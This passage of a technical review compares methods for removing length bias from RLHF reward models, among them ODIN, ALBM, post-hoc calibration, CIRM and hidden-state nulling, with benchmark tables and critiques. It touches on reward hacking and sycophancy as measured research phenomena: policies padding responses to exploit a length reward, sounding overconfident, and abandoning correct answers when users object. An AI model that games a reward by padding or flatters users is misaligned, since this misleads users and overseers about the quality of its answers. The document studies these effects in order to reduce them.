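The length head is useful during training, even though it is discarded afterwards. In Bradley-Terry training, each pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap in favor of the preferred response. In ODIN's test data, the preferred response is longer in 66% of pairs. Suppose the training data have the same split, the length head gives every longer response an advantage of 0.66, and the quality head has learned nothing yet. A pair then has an influence of 0.34 if the preferred response is longer and 0.66 if it is shorter. Weighted by their shares of the data, the two kinds of pair have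 equal total influence on the quality head. This has roughly the same effect as Singhal and colleagues' method of dropping pairs, but keeps all the data.

### What the quality head keeps

The researchers trained ODIN and an ordinary single-head model from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 preference pairs from Open Assistant. For each, they tried three learning rates and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Besides the Pearson and Spearman correlations, they report Kendall's tau, which is the share of all response pairs whose order is the same by reward and by length, minus the share whose order is reversed.

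| | Single head | ODIN without the right-angle term | Full ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.338 | −0.05 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, preferred response longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, preferred response shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

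(Kendall's tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's correlation, so the paper may have swapped the two figures for the single-head model.)

Removing the correlation lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and that loss comes from the makeup of the test set. If both kinds of pair were equally common, the single-head model would score 63.1% and full ODIN 63.9%, so by this measure the quality head kept all of the helpfulness signal.

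It also kept much of the preference for length. If the 66% share holds for the split test set, the quality head scores the longer response higher in

$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times (1 - 0.454) \approx 0.73$$

or 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the single-head model. A model that agreed with every label would do so in 66%. ODIN therefore removed only about five of the twelve excess percentage points. When people preferred the shorter response, the quality head still chose wrongly more often than not.

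Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, a 73–27 split gives a Kendall's tau of 0.46, but the reported tau is 0.008. The two values are consistent only if the reported correlation pools responses to different prompts, which can hide a preference for length within each prompt.

ODIN's training loss has the same weakness. A batch contains 128 pairs, mostly from different prompts if the data are shuffled. The loss computes one correlation over the preferred responses and another over the rejected ones, so it rarely compares two responses to the same prompt. The preference loss is unaffected by any offset that depends only on the prompt. Training can therefore bring the correlation toward zero by lowering all scores for prompts that tend to get long responses, without changing which response wins. Computing the correlation from the differences within each pair might fix this, but it would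 probably reduce accuracy more than the current loss does, because longer responses are preferred more often in these data.

### Policies trained on the quality head

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO and ReMax. ReMax is a version of REINFORCE that compares the reward of each sampled response with that of the response the policy produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's responses to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position.

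At every average length from 210 tokens up, ODIN's best policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the single-head reward. The starting model's responses averaged 220 tokens. Some of the single-head runs used a length penalty, and some capped the reward. The penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. ODIN produced better policies with the right-angle term than without it, despite slightly lower accuracy.

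*ODIN* explains the penalty's weaker results by noting that a linear penalty can remove only linear correlation, whereas the ODIN method also brought rank correlations to zero. But ODIN's loss also targets only linear correlation, so its advantage may instead come from what the backbone learns when a separate head accounts for length.

Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with length-penalty policies of similar average length. They preferred ODIN's in all five matchups, three with ReMax and two with PPO, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. Each student judged 90 samples and each sample got at least three ratings, so the study covers at most 240 comparisons. According to *ODIN*, the students were told to consider brevity and mark down unnecessary detail. Matching the average lengths limits the effect of this instruction but doesn't eliminate it.

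Some of the selected ODIN policies averaged 260 tokens, 40 more than the starting model. A quality head that still favors longer responses could cause this growth, and a comparison at equal length can't reveal that bias.

### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer can also leave training unchanged and correct the scores afterwards, as ArmoRM does with predicted verbosity. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length. It takes a batch of scored responses, estimates the usual reward at each length from responses of similar length, and subtracts that estimate from each score. Because the estimate is local, it can capture a nonlinear relationship between length and reward, which a fixed penalty per token can't. The method doesn't need the preference data, so it works on reward models that somebody else trained.

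Subtracting a function of length from the reward never changes the order of two equally long responses. If the reward model relied on length so heavily that it learned little about content, this correction can't add that knowledge. ODIN changes the model's hidden states, so it could make judgments between equally long responses better or worse. Accuracy on such pairs would show which, but *ODIN* doesn't report it.

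The evidence on the calibration is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues note that its developers reported an average gain of 2.93 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. They also tested it on five models with best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer models favored shorter responses after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The length-controlled win rate fell for two models and rose for two. A correction made after training can miss the within-prompt preference, as ODIN's loss can.

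Lamparth and colleagues also found that penalizing length during reinforcement learning can make a model less accurate while it expresses slightly more confidence in its answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and raised the penalty from 0 to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor expressed confidence in this way. The ODIN experiments didn't measure expressed confidence, so it may have shifted there too.

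*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly, using reward models trained on part of HH-RLHF. The preferred response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate of best-of-8 selection against the starting model.

| Base and method | Accuracy | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Win rate |
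|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no correction | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 | 68.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.45 | 79.76 | 59.01 | 69.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.08 | 78.61 | 59.50 | 71.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 | 72.59 |
| Gemma2-9B, no correction | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 | 62.91 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.31 | 79.41 | 51.81 | 62.69 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.81 | 76.81 | 56.69 | 63.46 |
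| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 | 66.68 |

ODIN did better than the penalty on both base models, though by less than a point on Gemma. When the researchers used the reward models to label pairs for DPO, ODIN's lead was 1.2 points on Qwen and 0.2 on Gemma. ODIN's remaining preference for length was similar to that in the original experiment. By the same calculation as before, it scored the longer response higher in about 63% of pairs on both base models, while the uncorrected reward models did so in 65% and 69%.

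FiMi-RM trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to have no correlation with that prediction. The FiMi-RM team found that reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off or dipped. Zero linear correlation with length is weak protection against a curve like this, because it still allows a preference for medium-length responses. In best-of-8 selection, ODIN tended to shift choices toward medium lengths.

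### Adding length back where the prompt calls for it

Zhao and colleagues doubt that the right correlation is zero at all, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build a reward model on this objection. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads but doesn't discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and sets how much the length score counts:

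$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

As with ArmoRM's gating network, $g(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. It could be near zero for a question about the capital of Australia and large for a request to explain how to jump-start a car. It can also be negative, which would favor short responses.

ALBM uses ODIN's length loss and orthogonality term, and trains the combined score on the preference pairs. It also trains each head to predict the preferences by itself. The extra heads increase the time needed to score a response by 0.75%.

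The main experiment used WebGPT and Vicuna-7B. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer response and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. These labels describe the outcome of each comparison, so they don't show whether the question needed a long response. For example, people may have preferred the shorter response because the longer one contained an error.

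| Reward model | Accuracy | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Spearman correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 62.2 | 80.6 | 35.8 | 0.511 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 55.7 | 62.8 | −0.107 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | −0.067 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | −0.021 |

ODIN lost 4.3 points here, far more than in its own paper. Nearly all of the loss occurs because ODIN no longer uses length. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the single-head model would score 58.2%, ODIN 57.9% and ALBM 61.5%, so ALBM's higher accuracy doesn't come only from favoring the more common kind of pair.

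People preferred the longer response in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, according to Singhal and colleagues. If that share applies to this test set, the single-head model chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, ODIN in 48% and ALBM in 59%. ALBM is closest to the human figure and has the correlation closest to zero, although it chooses longer responses more often than ODIN.

ALBM beat ODIN in every other setting the team tried, but didn't always match the uncorrected model:

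| Setting | Single head | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-static (conversations from HH-RLHF) | 63.4 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Stack | 60.7 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| WebGPT, Llama-3 8B as base | 64.5 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B as base | 63.3 | 58.7 | 62.9 |

These accuracies don't show whether $g(x)$ distinguishes between prompts, but a separate test by Bu and colleagues gives some evidence. They took pairs from four Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred responses and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed between the two versions. The single-head model's accuracy changed a lot in every forum, while ODIN's changed only slightly. The change in ALBM's accuracy varied between forums, roughly in line with how closely people's votes there followed length. This supports the idea that $g(x)$ distinguishes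 between prompts, but four forums are a small sample.

### ALBM's policies

The team then used PPO to train a policy against each WebGPT reward model, and used GPT-4o to compare each policy's responses with those of the policy trained on the single-head reward. The single-head policy's responses averaged 261 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model.

| Policy | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
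|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

ODIN's slight deficit doesn't contradict its original results, because its responses were 55 tokens shorter than the competing ones. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the original paper compared policies at equal length, while this comparison used the same training step. They also cite a less favorable test on OpenLLaMA-3B, in which ODIN's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19, against 18.97 for the uncorrected policy. ODIN's policy did worse than its own starting model (16.97), so the training run may have failed.

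ALBM's advantage over ODIN comes from prompts where people had preferred the longer response. There ALBM won 40% and lost 30%, while ODIN won 26% and lost 40%. On the other prompts, both had eight percentage points more wins than losses. An adaptive length reward should produce this pattern, but so would GPT-4o favoring longer responses, since ALBM's responses averaged 22 tokens longer than ODIN's and the comparison doesn't correct for length.

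The design also lets a policy gain reward by padding its responses to prompts that call for detail, because the length head rewards useful and useless tokens alike when $g(x)$ is positive.

It is also unclear which part of ALBM produces its gains. ALBM adds the prompt-dependent weight and separate preference losses for each head to ODIN, and Bu and colleagues don't test either addition alone. Fixing $g(x)$ at one value for all prompts would show whether adapting to the prompt works better than keeping a moderate preference for length everywhere.

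## How the methods compare on tests that vary length and style

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments, each with its own reward models and test data. Three papers from 2026 apply several corrections to the same already trained reward models. None includes ArmoRM or NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models, so they don't show whether a verbosity rating works better than a token count. They are still relevant to ArmoRM, which also started from a trained Bradley-Terry model, because they measure what such a model loses when a developer removes the effect of length from its scores.

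### Three corrections on RM-Bench

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared three corrections that need no retraining. The first is a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. The second is local regression, the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The third is the paper's own method, causal intervention for reward models (CIRM), which edits the model's internal activations.

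They applied these to two reward models. GRM has 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX is built on Llama 3, as is ArmoRM's backbone. For comparison, they tested INF, an uncorrected model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones. The last column gives the difference between Easy and Hard accuracy, which would be near zero for a model that ignored style.

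| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.43 | 75.74 | 49.82 | 71.33 | 38.6 |
| with length penalty | 82.39 | 77.11 | 59.55 | 73.02 | 22.8 |
| with local regression | 59.64 | 74.13 | 80.07 | 71.28 | −20.4 |
| with CIRM | 88.95 | 75.74 | 49.04 | 71.24 | 39.9 |
| GRM | 86.68 | 71.47 | 45.68 | 67.95 | 41.0 |
| with length penalty | 84.00 | 71.56 | 51.25 | 68.94 | 32.8 |
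| with local regression | 69.52 | 70.20 | 66.96 | 68.89 | 2.6 |
| with CIRM | 86.18 | 71.87 | 47.59 | 68.55 | 38.6 |
| INF (70B) | 92.76 | 79.69 | 52.40 | 74.95 | 40.4 |

When the correct response was plain and the wrong one was long or formatted, the uncorrected models chose correctly about half the time. INF, a much larger model, was more accurate than the small models in every column, but its gap between Easy and Hard was just as wide.

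The length penalty best preserved the helpfulness signal. On FsfairX, it raised Hard accuracy by 9.7 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.0, while Normal accuracy, measured on pairs of responses in the same style, rose slightly. More than half of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy remained. Some of that gap comes from Markdown, which a penalty on characters barely affects.

Local regression overcorrected FsfairX. The corrected model scored 20 points higher when the correct response was plain than when it was elaborate, so its preference had reversed from elaborate responses to plain ones. Fitting the curve to responses pooled from many prompts may be why the method misestimated the effect within a prompt.

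This reversal doesn't show up in the overall RM-Bench score or on RewardBench. FsfairX's overall RM-Bench score changed by only 0.05 points. On RewardBench, local regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, the best result of the three corrections. Because overall scores can miss such a reversal, the overall RM-Bench gain that Zhang and colleagues found for jointly trained attribute heads doesn't by itself show that those heads rely less on style.

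### Editing neurons instead of scores

CIRM targets five features of a response at once: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words that also occur in the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues ran 500 RewardBench examples through each reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token. For each feature, they picked the neurons whose activations had the highest and lowest Spearman correlations with it. Most of these neurons were in the early layers.

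When the corrected model scores a response, it replaces the activations of those neurons with their median over the 500 examples. If $m^*$ stands for these fixed values, the comparison between two responses becomes

$$r(x, y_1; m^*) - r(x, y_2; m^*)$$

The chosen neurons now contribute the same amount to both scores, so a difference in length can affect the comparison only through other neurons. In the paper's example, someone asks why leaves change color. FsfairX gave −3.03 to a long, formatted response with an invented "autumn hormone" and −3.05 to a short, correct one. With CIRM, the scores were −3.13 and −3.06, so the correct response ranked higher.

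That example isn't typical of the benchmark results. On RewardBench, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.68% to 86.80%, a gain of about three pairs out of 2,485. In pairs where the preferred response was shorter, the gain was 0.09 points, or at most two pairs. In pairs where the preferred response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy fell for both models. Shinoda and colleagues present the lack of a trade-off between Easy and Hard as CIRM's main advantage over the other corrections. But a correction that changes very little will also show no trade-off, and we would expect the Easy score to fall when a model stops rewarding style.

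The edit may have been too small. The researchers tuned the number of neurons on the same 500 examples, choosing about 21,000 for GRM but only 1,900 for FsfairX, out of 2.2 million. Only GRM's Hard accuracy improved, by 1.9 points.

The policies tell a somewhat different story. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. The results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench were:

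| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 37.53 | 47.47 | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| with length penalty | 44.49 | 40.18 | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| with local regression | 39.77 | 47.59 | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| with CIRM | 41.89 | 50.13 | 2,201 | 7.53 |
| FsfairX | 37.78 | 49.74 | 2,368 | 7.64 |
| with length penalty | 44.03 | 46.88 | 1,881 | 7.60 |
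| with local regression | 43.11 | 47.07 | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| with CIRM | 39.49 | 51.19 | 2,345 | 7.62 |
| INF (70B) | 40.63 | 49.61 | 2,201 | 7.42 |

CIRM raised both win rates without making responses noticeably shorter. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2-9b-it as the policy, CIRM again raised the length-controlled win rate with both reward models, by 0.4 and 2.4 points. So it seems to have changed which responses the reward models picked almost entirely for reasons other than length.

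The plain length penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate with both reward models and both policies. It also lowered the ordinary win rate every time, by 2.9 to 7.3 points. Which result matters more depends on whether the judge preferred the longer responses for their useful content. INF, the most accurate reward model on both benchmarks, produced a policy with a lower length-controlled win rate than either small model did with a length penalty, and this was also true for Gemma.

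### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues also tested newer reward models with the correction they used on DeBERTa, which removes a length direction from the hidden state. They call this nulling. With the direction scaled to length 1 and written as $p$, the corrected hidden state is

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

If the head is linear with weights $w$, the corrected reward is

$$w^{\top}h' = w^{\top}h - (w^{\top}p)\,(p^{\top}h)$$

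This has the same form as ArmoRM's penalty, with $p^{\top}h$ as the verbosity score and $w^{\top}p$ as the penalty coefficient. The two methods set that coefficient differently. ArmoRM's developers chose it to make the correlation between the adjusted reward and the verbosity score zero across a varied collection of responses. Nulling gives verbose and concise correct answers the same average reward, at least on the answers used to find the direction. Because both groups are correct, nulling separates a preference for length from a preference for correctness. It can still remove some preference for useful explanation, since the verbose versions were prompted to include more detail at each step.

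The coefficient can also be negative, which means the model gave verbose answers lower scores and nulling raises them. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one, before and after nulling.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | After nulling | Verbose correct answer | After nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
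| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

Removing the length direction cut DeBERTa's accuracy from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to chance, because the model had been relying on length. It scored longer answers higher, and the verbose correct answers were about 300 words longer than the incorrect ones. When the correct and incorrect answers were similar in length, it chose correctly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

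The four newer models could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so nulling raised their accuracy on verbose answers and left it nearly unchanged on concise ones. The improvement was large for three models but small and not statistically significant for Skywork-Llama-8B, so that model's bias against long answers probably doesn't lie along this one direction.

After nulling, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that nulling does no significant harm, but their test allowed a generous margin, ruling out only a loss of more than 5 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had gained the most on the verbose maths answers, lost 1.9 points.

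Nulling also raised the correlation between reward and length for all four newer models on RewardBench 2. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which would make the correction look like a failure if it were the only measure, but nulling had made the model much less sensitive to length in the maths test. ArmoRM's correction could look successful by the same measure even if the model were still sensitive to length, because its developers aimed for a correlation of zero and didn't publish a test with answers of fixed correctness.

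The team also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The selected responses beat those chosen by the original reward model in 51% to 54% of length-controlled comparisons for four of the models, but in only 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Long and short responses to the same prompt can also differ in quality, so this direction may have included some of the helpfulness signal.

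On maths problems, which need no judge, nulling raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. Local regression lowered the average to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points. For recent reward models, nulling was the safer of the two corrections, but there was little length bias to remove when the models chose among ordinary responses.

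### When correcting length changes something else

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues argued that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy toward another, which they call reward bias substitution. It can happen whenever the features a reward model wrongly favors are correlated with each other.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how. Suppose the reward is

$$r = a\,\ell + b\,c + w\,q$$

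where $\ell$ is length, $c$ is how confident the response sounds and $q$ is its quality. Suppose also that the starting policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution in which each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of length with confidence, and $\tau$ its correlation with quality. If a developer removes the length term $a\,\ell$, the averages under the optimal policy change by

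$$\Delta c = -\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta q = -\frac{\tau\,a}{\beta}$$

Long responses often contain more hedging, so $\rho$ may well be negative. With $\rho = -0.3$ and $a = \beta = 0.5$, removing the length bonus makes the average response 0.3 standard deviations more confident. If $\tau$ is 0.2, quality also falls by 0.2 standard deviations. The reward's weight on confidence, $b$, hasn't changed. Confidence rises because the length bonus no longer encourages hedging as a side effect. "Substitution" is perhaps too strong a word, since part of the added confidence is what the rest of the reward would have produced without the length bonus.

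Both correlations describe the starting policy's responses, while benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench use a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues use this difference to prove that benchmark scores can't guarantee that a correction works. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction and the benchmark data the same. The correction succeeds for the first policy, succeeds with a side effect on another feature for the second, causes harmful or useless substitution for the third, and lowers quality without any substitution for the fourth. The benchmark scores are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each response.

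The proof shows that such cases exist, but benchmarks may still be informative most of the time. The same paper cites an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, in which a length penalty made a policy less accurate. They trained policies on rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and four random seeds per penalty. They then asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

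| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

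Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The row below it gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

At the highest penalty, the policy's confidence also predicted its errors less well. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policy hadn't become worse at everything.

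The evidence for substitution is thinner. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the calibration error comes from wrong answers. A penalty that lowered quality directly could produce much of this pattern. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, and that they used one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

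The result is also hard to apply to length bias because the reward model may have had little or no preference for long responses to begin with. The unpenalized policy's responses were only 12 tokens longer than the starting model's, although a 256-token cap during training limited their growth. In the maths test above, the same reward model was less likely to choose a correct answer when that answer was verbose. The experiment therefore mostly shows the effect of a strong push for brevity, and is weaker evidence about a penalty just large enough to cancel a bias. With the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

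Sycophancy is a partial counterexample. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so one might expect a length penalty to make a policy more sycophantic. Yet in the GRPO runs, the policy's tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objected didn't change significantly, so a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that a policy will substitute one for the other.

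### Correcting several features at once

Correcting for every unwanted feature would solve the problem by reducing the simplified reward above to $w\,q$, but nobody has a complete list of these features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers who correct several features claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured. They also warn that correcting correlated features together can remove useful information that the features share. Their GRPO experiment corrects only length, so it doesn't test correcting several features at once.

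A broader correction need not reduce accuracy much. When Fein and colleagues nulled directions for length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 69.3%, the same as for length alone. But they found no direction that would remove sycophancy without side effects. When nulling reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions, it also made something else worse, often by reducing agreement with correct suggestions too. Using CIRM's five features also barely changed FsfairX's dependence on style. Neither experiment included training policies and measuring their confidence or sycophancy, so it is still unknown whether a broader correction prevents substitution.

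ArmoRM corrects many objectives, but only for verbosity, and verbosity is the only attribute with a negative weight in NVIDIA's five-weight formula. Both methods therefore carry the same risk as a length penalty. A verbosity rating may reduce that risk slightly because it accounts for how much detail the prompt calls for. It doesn't address the link between brevity and confidence, since a response without hedging would usually get a lower verbosity rating too. Nadaf's probe found that ArmoRM scored a confident tone higher, but it tested only two pairs.

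The remedy that Lamparth and colleagues propose is to compare policies. A developer would run best-of-n selection or a short training run with and without the verbosity penalty, preferably from two different starting models, then measure confidence and sycophancy along with length and quality. None of the 30 published corrections in their survey reports all of this. If quality falls, the developer can retry with a fraction $k$ of the penalty:

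$$r' = r - k\,\lambda\,v, \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

If some value of $k$ gives better quality than no penalty, the full penalty was too strong. If no value does, the verbosity score contained information about helpfulness, and a weaker penalty only reduces how much of that information is lost.
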